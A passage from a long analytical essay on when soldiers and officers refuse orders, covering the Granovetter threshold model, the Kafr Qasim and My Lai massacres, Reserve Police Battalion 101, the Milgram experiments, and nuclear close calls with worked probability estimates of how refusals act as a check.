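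Later research is less encouraging than the original numbers. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of non-violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, partly because recent movements were smaller at their peak and governments had learned to deal with them. Alexei Anisin re-examined the data in the same year and argued that protesters who threw stones or petrol bombs did about as well as strictly peaceful ones.

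*Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union* compares all 15 Soviet republics. Subordinates defected in 13 of them but commanders in only three. The study found four different combinations of conditions that led to defection, which suggests that looking for a single cause is a mistake. However, the state these men served was disappearing, so it can be hard to tell whether a man defected from his government or had already been abandoned by it.

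The strongest evidence that defection can matter is its timing in individual cases. Hasina fled within a day of learning that the army would not shoot. She was already in serious trouble, but that morning she still had police willing to kill for her.

### How one refusal spreads or dies out

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that explains why similar armies can behave differently. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His example was a riot, but the model also works for a mutiny.

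Suppose a ruler orders ten units to fire on a crowd. The commander of unit A will refuse whatever anyone else does, so his threshold is 0. The commander of B will refuse once one other unit has, C once two have, and so on up to J, who waits for nine. When A refuses, B does too. That makes two, so C refuses, and this continues until all ten units have refused.

If the commander of B were slightly more cautious and waited for two other units to refuse first, only A would refuse, because every other unit would be waiting for at least two refusals. The other nine units would obey, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

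| Situation | Thresholds, A to J | Units that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original commanders | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B is slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B is cautious, but a false rumour says two units are refusing | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The original commanders, but the ruler replaces A in time with someone who always obeys | never, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

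The false rumour works because B and C believe it and refuse. With A, that makes three real refusals, enough for D to refuse too, and the rest follow. Singh describes a similar process in Moscow in 1991. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side convinced the army and the public that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to believe it too, and called off the attack.

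Xu's case looks more like the last row. He was ready to refuse on his own, and Yang removed him within hours. Some other commanders might have followed Xu if he had kept his post and they had known he refused. But rumours of a mutiny reached the troops, and no mutiny followed. A former soldier of the 39th Group Army told Jacobs and Buckley that he took extra ammunition because his biggest fear was having to fight the 38th. News of a refusal can make other soldiers feel safer about refusing, or it can make them afraid of the men who refused. Granovetter's model includes only the first reaction.

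The model also implies that whether an army fires is weak evidence of the average soldier's conscience. Soldiers may shoot even when nearly all of them would rather not, if each is waiting for someone else to refuse first.

### What makes refusal more likely

These cases give mixed support to the common expectation that conscripts are less willing to shoot than picked troops. The expectation is plausible, because conscripts come from ordinary families and will soon go back to them, while career soldiers in elite units have more to lose. It fits Iran, where the government relied on the Guards and the Basij rather than its conscript-heavy regular army, but it fits the two older cases badly. If Yeltsin was right about the Alpha Group, one of the most carefully selected units in the Soviet Union refused, while ordinary young soldiers fired in Beijing.

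Soldiers' ties to a crowd affect whether they will fire on it, and governments know this. A source told American intelligence that about 200 trainee policemen had regularly marched with the Beijing protesters, which may be one reason why the leaders turned to the army. The leaders then pulled out soldiers who had spent days talking to students. Ethnic and religious divisions also help rulers keep troops loyal. The political scientist Theodore McLauchlin has argued that officers recruited from a favoured minority have a strong reason to stay loyal, because they expect to suffer with the government if it falls. Soldiers from the excluded groups may then be more ready to leave. In Syria after 2011, many Sunni soldiers deserted while the mainly Alawite core of the army fought on.

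Non-violence helps protect a crowd because soldiers who are not in danger have less reason to fire. In Beijing, bricks and iron bars frightened the troops and gave their commanders an excuse to use force. Yet the defenders in Moscow were making petrol bombs, and Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian defence analyst, writes in *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* that they became more aggressive as the soldiers' morale sank. Yazov seems to have been deterred by the number of people he would have had to kill and the fighting that might follow. A large crowd that is mostly peaceful but would clearly resist may be harder to attack than a small one that is completely non-violent.

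Money can push soldiers towards firing or towards refusing. Iran's Revolutionary Guards own large businesses that depend on the government's survival. Bangladesh's army earns money and prestige from UN peacekeeping. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in 2025 that his office had warned the army it might lose that role if it joined in the repression. The army says it never received such a message directly.

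Surveillance works partly by stopping soldiers from finding out what others think. Deng and his allies disconnected many of the special telephones that senior officials used to talk to each other, according to a former party researcher who helped circulate the petition. Many rulers also keep several armed forces that watch one another, such as a national guard, an interior ministry force and a party militia. If one refuses an order, the ruler can send another, unless the second takes the first one's refusal as a sign that the ruler is finished. But rival forces cooperate badly in a real war and may resent each other enough to start a coup. A ruler who could use machines instead might avoid some of these problems.

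Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has told officers that the party survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal, and has blamed the Soviet collapse partly on the party's loss of control over the military. As Torigian points out, Xi lacks Deng's prestige as a revolutionary commander, and nobody can be sure how his generals would respond to the order Xu received. Officers who have watched the trial may admire Xu, but they also know that he was imprisoned and that the army entered Beijing without him.

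## How often do soldiers refuse to take part in atrocities?

On 29 October 1956, several units of the Israeli Border Police received orders to shoot villagers who broke a curfew. One platoon killed almost fifty people at Kafr Qasim, while officers in neighbouring villages let people go home. Such a comparison is rarely possible for a massacre, because we usually don't know what other men would have done with the same order on the same day.

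### One order, several villages

Kafr Qasim was an Arab village in Israel, a few hundred metres from the border with Jordan. Its people were Israeli citizens, but they lived under military rule and a permanent night curfew. Israel was about to invade Egypt and feared that Jordan would join the war. Colonel Issachar Shadmi, the brigade commander for the border area, moved the start of the curfew to 5 p.m. The village head heard about the change at 4:30, when about 400 villagers were still at work.

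Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded the Border Police battalion under Shadmi, had briefed his officers that afternoon. According to Palquest's *Kafr Qasim, 29 October 1956*, the men sent to the village had orders to shoot to kill anyone they saw outside after five, including women, children and people returning from elsewhere. When the army released the trial records in 2022, The Jerusalem Post reported that Haim Levy, a company commander, had testified that Malinki called a number of casualties "desirable". Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan, whose platoon went to Kafr Qasim, said Malinki had told the officers that there would be killing but no murder. Levy, asked in court about this distinction, said he saw no difference (Aderet (2022), in *Transcripts of Kafr Qasem massacre trial revealed*).

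Over the next hour and a half, Dahan's men stopped villagers coming home by bicycle, cart and truck, and shot them in groups. Nearly half of the dead were children. The official death toll is 47, according to *If the eye is not blind nor the heart closed* (Segev, 2006). The village memorial adds an unborn child and an old man who had a heart attack when he heard that his son was dead.

Lieutenant Nimrod Lampert, aged 22, had the same order at Kafr Bara. In a Haaretz interview half a century later, summarised in English by CounterPunch (2008), he said he had understood it as an order "to murder people in cold blood". When villagers arrived after five, he told his men to spare them. When Levy came by and remarked that people had died elsewhere but not there, Lampert asked him whether they should take people out of their homes and shoot them.

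The senior officer at Jaljulya was Binyamin Kol, a Jewish refugee from Germany. During the Kristallnacht pogrom of 1938, when he was about seven, a Nazi policeman had told him to run home fast. Kol remembered this when Arab workers reached his checkpoint. He fired in the air and shouted at them in Arabic to go home fast.

Three accounts of the Kafr Qasim massacre differ on how many officers refused the order, but in each of them most officers held fire. Rothschild, in *'Bad apple' narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*, writes that only one of eight carried it out. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* reports that two of three units ignored it. Uri Avnery, whose magazine published the full story, remembered a few casualties in one other village in *Publishing the story of the massacre at Kafr Qasim*.

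The comparison is strongest between Dahan, Lampert and Kol, because all three served under Malinki, received his order to shoot and met villagers coming home late. It is weaker for the other units, because the trial records also mention directives to let returning residents into their homes, so some officers may have had a milder order. The assignment of officers to villages was also not random.

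The comparison is also between lieutenants, not soldiers. Lampert's men held fire because he told them to, and most of Dahan's men seem to have followed him just as readily. Dahan claimed in court that he had told a squad to let people through and that a hot-tempered subordinate had started the shooting. The judges did not believe him. Their judgment, which the legal scholar Leora Bilsky quotes at length in *Kufr Qassem*, describes a villager begging Dahan to say why he wanted to shoot them. Dahan told him to shut up, gave the order to fire and joined in with his own submachine gun. Seven refusals out of eight would be impressive, but each would be one lieutenant's decision for a whole platoon.

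The men who refused did not see themselves as heroes. Kol testified that he had been "envious" of Dahan when he heard how many people had died at Kafr Qasim. Lampert faced anger from his fellow officers and threatening phone calls for two years after the trial. Levy told the court that he now found the order unreasonable but had thought it reasonable at the time.

Hatred explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Segev argues that the policemen killed both because they hated Arabs and because they had orders. Bilsky points to the Border Police's years on the border, when they shot at people crossing from Jordan and stopped distinguishing them from Arab citizens. But the officers who held fire belonged to the same force. Shalom Ofer, one of Dahan's squad commanders, said in 1986, "We were like the Germans", according to openDemocracy's *Almighty military order*. Kol, by contrast,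 thought of a German who had let him go.

### When must a soldier disobey?

Eleven Border Policemen stood trial, and in October 1958 a military court convicted eight of them. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, had to decide when a soldier is guilty of a crime for obeying an order. He ruled that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but he did not want them to examine the legality of every order or to disobey because they had a feeling that something was wrong. The illegality of such an order, he wrote, "must wave like a black flag" over it. The violation has to be obvious to anyone, not only to lawyers, "if the eye is not blind and the heart is not impenetrable or corrupt".

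The other officers' restraint hurt Dahan's defence that he had had no choice. The court answered that local commanders with the same order had realised they must disobey it. Orbach argues in *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) that the doctrine came out of a bitter fight between the two main lawyers in the courtroom as well as from Halevy himself.

Other legal systems use similar tests, though some ask more of the soldier:

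- The statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) excuses a soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.
- American soldiers may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, while German orders must respect human dignity and serve a military purpose, according to Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*.
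- The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, teaches that a soldier is guilty if he knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made the order unlawful.

"Manifest" illegality is harder to define. Osiel (1998), in *Obeying Orders*, lists three signs that courts look for: irregular procedure, moral gravity and a clear legal prohibition. He notes that they often conflict. At Kafr Qasim the order was plainly monstrous, but Dahan received it in the ordinary way, at a briefing by his battalion commander. He could hardly have spotted the irregularity, which was that Shadmi had changed the curfew hours without written authority from the military governor, the only person with the power to impose a curfew.

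Halevy's test also depends on the soldier's own conscience, which it is supposed to correct. A soldier who has learned to see villagers as enemies may see no flag over the order. Rothschild objects that a standard derived from a massacre makes lesser abuses look lawful. The test has still had some force. In 1988 an Israeli colonel, Yehuda Meir, ordered troops to break the limbs of Palestinian detainees. They obeyed, although Crimes of War's *Command Responsibility* calls the illegality of his orders "blatant and undeniable". A military tribunal convicted Meir in 1991 and demoted him to private.

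The punishments after Kafr Qasim were too light to frighten anyone into refusing. The court sentenced Malinki to 17 years and Dahan to 15. An appeal court cut these to 14 and ten years and gave most of the others three, according to the research institute Akevot. After further reductions and pardons, all eight were free by November 1959. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of murder and fined him ten cents for changing the curfew. Lampert faced two years of threats, while Malinki went on to run security at Israel's nuclear research centre.

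### My Lai

On the morning of 16 March 1968, about a hundred American soldiers of Charlie Company entered the hamlet of My Lai in South Vietnam. They expected to fight a Viet Cong battalion but found almost no one except women, children and old men, and killed them over the next few hours. The US Army counted 347 dead. The Vietnamese government lists 504, including people whom another American company killed in the nearby hamlet of My Khe.

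The company's commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had briefed his men the evening before, and they later disagreed about whether he had told them to kill women and children. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, had villagers herded to a ditch and explicitly ordered his men to shoot them.

Several soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot villagers. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, testified that Lieutenant William Calley told him to fire into the ditch and that he refused. James Dursi had helped bring villagers to the ditch. Paul Meadlo, who was crying as he fired, asked Dursi why he wasn't shooting, and Dursi said that he couldn't and wouldn't. Elsewhere in the village, Michael Bernhardt kept his rifle slung. Nobody punished these men for refusing, but other soldiers fired in their place. There is no reliable count of how many refused, because the evidence comes from investigations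 that began a year or more later, when every witness had a reason to remember holding fire.

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who did the most to help the villagers, had received no order to kill them. He was flying a small observation helicopter above the village with his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, and his gunner, Lawrence Colburn. He marked wounded civilians with smoke so that the troops would treat them, but then saw that soldiers had killed them. He landed beside the ditch and asked Calley about the people in it. Calley, who outranked him, told him to mind his own business.

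A little later Thompson saw soldiers heading for a bunker where villagers were hiding. He landed between the soldiers and the bunker and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting the villagers. He coaxed the villagers out and persuaded the pilot of a larger helicopter to fly them to safety. Accounts differ on how many villagers there were, but it was roughly ten. On a last pass over the ditch, Andreotta saw something move, climbed down among the bodies and brought out a living child, whom they flew to a hospital.

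Back at base, Thompson angrily reported the killings to his superiors. Word reached Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who commanded the operation, and an order to stop the killing went out by radio. Charlie Company quickly obeyed. By then most of the people it would find were dead, so nobody can say how many lives the order saved. The soldiers' compliance suggests that a senior officer could have stopped the massacre hours earlier by asking what was happening.

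Thompson had several advantages over Maples and Dursi. He had his own helicopter and two armed crewmen who trusted him. He wasn't part of Charlie Company, so he didn't have to live with its men afterwards. He could also see the whole village from the air, while a rifleman saw only the people in front of him. His act was braver than a refusal, but an army can't count on a sympathetic pilot being there to intervene.

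The army first concealed the massacre. The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, reported that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed about 20 civilians. Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, exposed it by writing to the president and members of Congress in March 1969. A military inquiry followed, and the army charged 14 officers with covering up the killings. It later dropped most of the charges. Separate courts-martial acquitted Henderson and Medina.

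Calley was the only person a court convicted. He argued that he had obeyed Medina. The judge told the jury that an unlawful order was no excuse if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have recognised it as unlawful, which is close to Halevy's test. In 1971 the jury convicted him of murdering 22 people, and he received a life sentence. President Nixon had him moved to house arrest, and he was free within about three years. Thompson got death threats. The army had given him a medal soon after the massacre, with a citation that falsely described a crossfire, and he threw it away. In 1998 the army honoured him and his crew for what they had actually done.

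### Reserve Police Battalion 101

A man who refused at Kafr Qasim or My Lai had reason to fear the consequences, but at Józefów in occupied Poland a commander told his men beforehand that they could decline. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had almost 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, many of them too old for the army. At dawn on 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, with tears in his eyes, told them that they had to round up the town's 1,800 Jews, send the Jewish men who were fit for work to a camp, and shoot everyone else. He asked them to think of the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

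One man stepped forward, and his captain started berating him until Trapp cut the captain off. Another ten or twelve men then handed in their rifles and waited for a different assignment. Together, these men made up between 2 and 3 per cent of the battalion. The rest killed about 1,500 people, most of them in the forest outside the town, at point-blank range.

The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed that day in *Ordinary Men* (1992) from interrogations of 210 members of the battalion by West German prosecutors in the 1960s. He found that more men dropped out once the shooting had begun. Some asked their sergeants to release them. Others hid in the town, took as long as they could over each trip to the forest, or shot past their victims. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting in one of these ways, and that at least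 80 per cent kept shooting until the end.

The quiet methods worked because the officers tolerated them. One lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, had said the night before that he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children. Trapp gave him other work and later let him transfer home to Hamburg.

At later massacres, the battalion's commanders also left much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, or had the policemen force people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, which most of the men found easier than shooting. When small patrols went into the forests to hunt for Jews in hiding, officers often had more volunteers than they needed. Browning estimates that by the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and deported another 45,000.

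Browning thinks most of the men killed because they did not want to look weak or leave the dirty work to their comrades. Many of those who stepped out said they were too soft for the job, and so did not challenge what the others were doing. Daniel Goldhagen used the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), but argued that the men killed because they shared a German form of antisemitism aimed at eliminating the Jews, and thought the killing was right. They knew they could decline, and most didn't. Some took proud photographs, and many were crueller than their orders required. He thought Browning had been too willing to believe murderers who told a prosecutor that they had been reluctant.

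Browning answered that peer pressure and indoctrination had made killers of people with no such history. The battalion included 14 men from Luxembourg who, as far as the thin evidence shows, behaved much like the Germans, though this is a small group to rest an argument on. The disagreement affects how much we can infer from Józefów about other armies. If Browning is right, few soldiers in most ordinary units would refuse such orders. If Goldhagen is right, so few men stepped out because few of them objected to killing Jews, and the case is weaker evidence of how soldiers treat orders they think are wrong.

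Neither historian thinks the men killed to save their own lives. After the war, many defendants claimed that they would have been shot for refusing. But in hundreds of trials, no defence lawyer documented a case of someone being shot for refusing to kill unarmed civilians, though such evidence would have greatly helped their clients. In a 1988 article, the historian David Kitterman examined more than a hundred reported refusals by German soldiers, policemen and SS men, and found none that had led to an execution. Most of those who refused suffered no serious consequences, though some were threatened, transferred or denied promotion.

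Klaus Hornig, a police lieutenant and lawyer, was treated worse than any other man in Kitterman's study. He refused to shoot Soviet prisoners and told his men that German military law allowed them to refuse too. He ended up in the Buchenwald concentration camp, officially for undermining morale. The Nazi authorities could tolerate a man who said his nerves were not up to shooting, because plenty of others would do it, but if an officer told his men they had a right to refuse, the whole unit might have done so.

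Kitterman's sample would miss any refuser whom the SS quietly murdered, because he would have left no testimony. Soldiers at the time also did not have his statistics, and many may sincerely have feared being killed if they refused. The men at Józefów did not have that excuse, because they had watched a dozen comrades decline to take part and come to no harm.

### Obedience and reluctance

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from laboratory experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In 1961 he recruited men around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, using 30 switches that rose from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter prompted him up to four times, starting with "Please continue" and ending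 with "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the first version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts, even though the actor pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering.

Milgram then varied the set-up, and the results changed enormously.

| What Milgram changed | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| First version, victim in another room | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
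| Volunteer had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his instructions by telephone | About 20% |
| Two fellow "teachers", both actors, refused to go on | 10% |
| Another "teacher" pressed the switch while the volunteer did a supporting task | 93% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 0% |

Kafr Bara and Jaljulya resembled the telephone version of the experiment, since Malinki was not there when the villagers arrived. In that version, some of the men secretly used the lowest switch while telling the experimenter that they were raising the voltage. The last two rows of the table matter more for a chain of command. Almost everyone kept going when somebody else did the harm, and the policemen of Battalion 101 saw their part in the trains the same way. Everyone stopped when the people in charge openly disagreed with each other.

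Milgram believed that people under authority enter a state in which they no longer feel responsible for what they do, but later researchers doubt this. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher point out that the prompt most like an order, which told volunteers they had no choice, hardly ever worked. They think the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science. The writer Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that many volunteers had suspected a trick, and that those who fully believed in the shocks were more likely to stop. Both findings make the 65 per cent obedience rate less alarming. Haslam and Reicher's account is less reassuring about armies, though, because officers who want a massacre usually give reasons for it, as Malinki did when he promised that a few deaths would bring quiet and Trapp did when he mentioned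 the bombing of Germany.

S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, made a more hopeful claim about soldiers in *Men Against Fire* (1947). He wrote that, on average, no more than 15 per cent of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a given Second World War battle, or perhaps 25 per cent in the best units. He attributed this partly to fear and partly to an upbringing that had taught them not to kill. The army changed its training in response, and Marshall later reported that about 55 per cent had fired in Korea.

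Marshall probably did not measure these ratios. He said they came from group interviews with about 400 infantry companies just after combat. The historian Roger Spiller showed in 1988 that Marshall could not have held nearly so many interviews, and that his surviving notebooks contain no firing figures. An officer who had accompanied him did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war, and found that they complained more about men firing too much than too little. Some soldiers do hold back in battle, but nobody knows what share. Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about atrocities, because soldiers in battle may hold their fire to avoid being shot.

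In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Those who were very angry or had seen heavy combat were about twice as likely to have done so. Some engineers therefore argue that robots, which feel no rage or fear, would behave better.

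The answers were anonymous, but people were only saying what they would do. The real rate of reporting is probably lower, because accusing a friend is harder than ticking a box. Reporting matters because it can save people even when the person who reports could not stop the shooting himself. My Lai ended when Thompson's complaint reached a lieutenant colonel. It might have ended sooner if Bernhardt or Dursi had had a radio and somebody willing to listen.

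### What the refusals achieved

Lampert and Kol completely prevented killing by refusing. They had an order to shoot, they controlled the only armed men at the checkpoint, and the villagers were indoors before anyone could send a replacement. Few cases of refusal are so clear. General Xu Qinxian refused just as firmly in Beijing, but his superiors had two weeks to work around his refusal, while Lampert and Kol had to hold out for only an evening.

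Thompson directly saved about a dozen people at My Lai, where 347 or 504 died, depending on the count. He saved an unknown number more by reporting the killing.

As far as the evidence shows, the men who declined at the ditch and in the forest at Józefów saved nobody. If a fifth of a firing squad drops out, the others need a quarter more time to kill the same number of people. Trapp's men had all day, and the victims could not leave. A private's refusal could make a difference only if enough others joined him, and the dozen men who stepped out at Józefów made that less likely by calling themselves weak. The men who refused did avoid becoming murderers, and later courts were right to hold it against those who stayed in line that they could have refused too.

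The refusal rate varied widely between these cases. Perhaps seven officers in eight refused around Kafr Qasim, while about one policeman in forty stepped out at Józefów. The sample is skewed towards obedience, because people are more likely to investigate massacres that took place than ones that refusals prevented. Nobody would have asked Lampert why no one was killed at Kafr Bara if there had been no deaths at Kafr Qasim.

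## How much can be inferred from disasters that did not happen?

Successful refusals are overrepresented among the refusals people know about. An officer who stops a disaster may end up in the history books, but if his superior overrules him, people will probably forget him. Suppose 1,000 people refuse an order and 50 of them prevent something. Historians write about 40 of those 50, but only 19 of the other 950. Readers then see 59 refusals, of which 40 worked, and conclude that refusal succeeds 68 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples below unless a source is named. The gap arises because the example assumes that successes are much more likely than failures to be recorded.

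Secrecy makes the nuclear record less reliable. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that governments have strong incentives to hide close calls and occasionally have reasons to exaggerate them. He treats the known cases as a lower bound. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) warns that the cases it identifies may be only a small part of the total, and that the United States and Britain look accident-prone partly because they release more information than other nuclear powers. No one has reported a comparable incident in China, but this may only reflect Chinese secrecy. Podvig thinks the most serious Soviet incidents are known, despite the lack of documents. That is plausible, since many Soviet officers talked after their country collapsed, but Chinese and North Korean officers have had no such opportunity.

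A nuclear war would also have killed many of the people who could describe how it began. The survivors might never learn that a duty officer had doubted the alarm, so it is almost impossible to find a nuclear equivalent of the soldier who refused in vain. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020) argues that nuclear weapons research suffers from a "survivability bias".

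In its extreme form, this argument makes the absence of nuclear war useless as evidence. Suppose each serious alarm has a 1 per cent chance of causing a war in a safe history and a 20 per cent chance in a dangerous one. The chance of getting through ten alarms without war is then 90 per cent in the safe history and 11 per cent in the dangerous one, so ten peaceful outcomes seem to favour the safe history by about eight to one. But if a war would kill everyone, anyone alive to ask the question will see peace in either history, and some philosophers conclude that we learn nothing from seeing it.

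That conclusion holds only if a war would leave no survivors. Stigler (2016) reports in *The Danger of False Peril* that some estimates of the dead in a war between the superpowers exceeded 200 million, at a time when the world had about three billion people. Lewis and colleagues cite later research suggesting that smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Either catastrophe would probably have left many people alive to study it, so the fact that neither has happened is some evidence of safety.

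### Luck or careful people?

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky. They credit individuals who used their own judgement, "often in disobedience of protocol". Pelopidas, one of Lewis's three co-authors, later led a European research project on the subject. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Commission summary of the project, he counts technical failures and breaches of protocol that averted disaster as luck. He claims that the world avoided unwanted explosions "also thanks to luck", not that deterrence did nothing. He had argued in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

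The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, reviewed the alleged close calls and rejected the view that luck prevented nuclear war. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

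If an officer ignores a bad instruction, Pelopidas can call it luck because nobody planned for it, while Tertrais can call it prudence. The answer depends on whether another officer in his position would have done the same. Petrov was on duty only because someone was ill, and Chatham House thinks his scientific background made him more critical of the satellite data than a colleague might have been, which supports the luck interpretation. But only one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s, so rejecting a suspicious message seems to have been normal.

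Lewis and colleagues also overstate the amount of disobedience. They repeat the mistaken story that Petrov did not pass on the alarm, and the American duty officers of 1980 mostly followed their checklists. Perroots and Minter, who did not consult their superiors during Able Archer, are better examples.

Podvig thinks Soviet officers generally shared two of Petrov's reasons for doubt, that their equipment was unreliable and that a nuclear war would begin only after a long crisis. These beliefs protected the country from false alarms, but they would not always do so. Officers might trust a more reliable system too much, and during a long crisis they would be expecting an attack. So Tertrais could be right that the officers were careful, and Pelopidas could also be right that the world was lucky that the alarms happened when they did.

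Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the main challenge to the idea that good design kept the peace. He showed that safeguards can cause accidents. In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring the early-warning radar there so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communication line. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would in an attack. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 also came from precautions, the first from a simulation for testing computers and the second from a message for testing communication lines.

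Sagan later argued that extra guards can make a nuclear site less safe if each guard relies on the others to be alert. We therefore learn little from counting the people or machines that check a decision unless we also know how they affect one another.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose there have been ten serious false alarms and no war. If each alarm had the same probability *p* of causing a war, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all ten was (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest rate compatible with this record at 95 per cent confidence, we set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

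*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If the true rate were higher than 26 per cent per alarm, ten peaceful outcomes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The rate could be far lower than 26 per cent, and a rate of zero would fit the record better.

The same calculation gives very different limits depending on what we count:

| Record without a nuclear war | Highest rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
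|---|---|
| The 4 American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980 | 53% per conference |
| 10 serious false alarms (illustrative) | 26% per alarm |
| The 13 incidents listed by Lewis and colleagues | 21% per incident |
| The 147 American display conferences of 1979 and early 1980 about possible threats | 2% per conference |
| The 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki | 3.6% per year |

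Finding more near-misses lowers the upper limit on the risk from each one, but it also means that the world took that risk more often, and the two effects cancel out. In every row, if the true risk were at the limit, the chance of at least one war over the whole record would have been 95 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war therefore can't rule out that the Cold War was very likely to end in one, however many false alarms researchers discover.

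Governments have set safety targets far beyond anything that experience could confirm. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1955 US Army report that proposed limits to make the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion in the United States comparable to that of natural disasters. The suggested limit for a hydrogen bomb going off was a 1 in 100,000 chance a year. The country would need about 300,000 years without such an accident to confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence from its record alone. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers must therefore estimate such risks from tests and models. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, cautions that American assessments of this kind are subjective and may not take enough account of human error.

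Alarms also differ in how dangerous they are. Stigler reports that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and even". If one in three was correct, that single crisis was more dangerous than dozens of routine alarms combined, and averaging them would hide this. Stigler doubts that the threat was so serious, but the peaceful ending can't settle the question, because an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

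For these reasons Bennett prefers to study how each close call unfolded. Nuclear forces, unlike airlines and anaesthetists, have too few near-misses to learn from statistics. Case studies can show which routes to nuclear use deserve most attention, though he doubts they will produce a clear estimate of the risk. James Scouras, writing in the same collection, describes close calls as a necessary but "incomplete and uncertain" guide to the future.

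Even in a careful case study, the estimated risk depends on whether the safeguards were independent. Suppose Petrov had a 50 per cent chance of confirming his alarm, each of the three command centres above him then had a 10 per cent chance of believing him, and the leaders had a 5 per cent chance of launching without waiting for explosions. If the centres judged independently, the chance of war was 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000. If all three relied on the same satellite data and would have been right or wrong together, the chance was 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, which is a hundred times higher even though the individual error rates are the same.

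### When many people have to agree

An old argument for involving many people in violence is that one of them may refuse. Suppose an operation needs 50 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. If they all decide identically, the chance of any refusal is only 2 per cent. The average number of refusals per operation is one in both cases, but people who decide identically all refuse together, in about one operation out of fifty.

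Real people fall in between, because they share training, orders and fears. They may also be replaceable. The table shows how much these assumptions matter when the average refusal rate is held at 2 per cent.

| Assumptions about the 50 people | Chance that refusal stops the operation |
|---|---|
| Everyone is needed and decides independently | 64% |
| Everyone is needed; in one operation out of ten the orders are shocking and each person refuses with probability 20%, but otherwise nobody refuses | 10% |
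| Everyone is needed and all decide identically | 2% |
| Everyone decides independently, but each has a substitute who is equally likely to refuse | 2% |

Giving each person one substitute weakens the check about as much as making all 50 think alike. That is why refusals at My Lai and Józefów saved so few people, while a consent rule with no substitutes can give one person a real veto.

An operation may also have more people than it needs. If ten soldiers are assigned to a job that any eight can do, at least three must refuse to stop it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one refuses but only a 7 per cent chance that three or more do.

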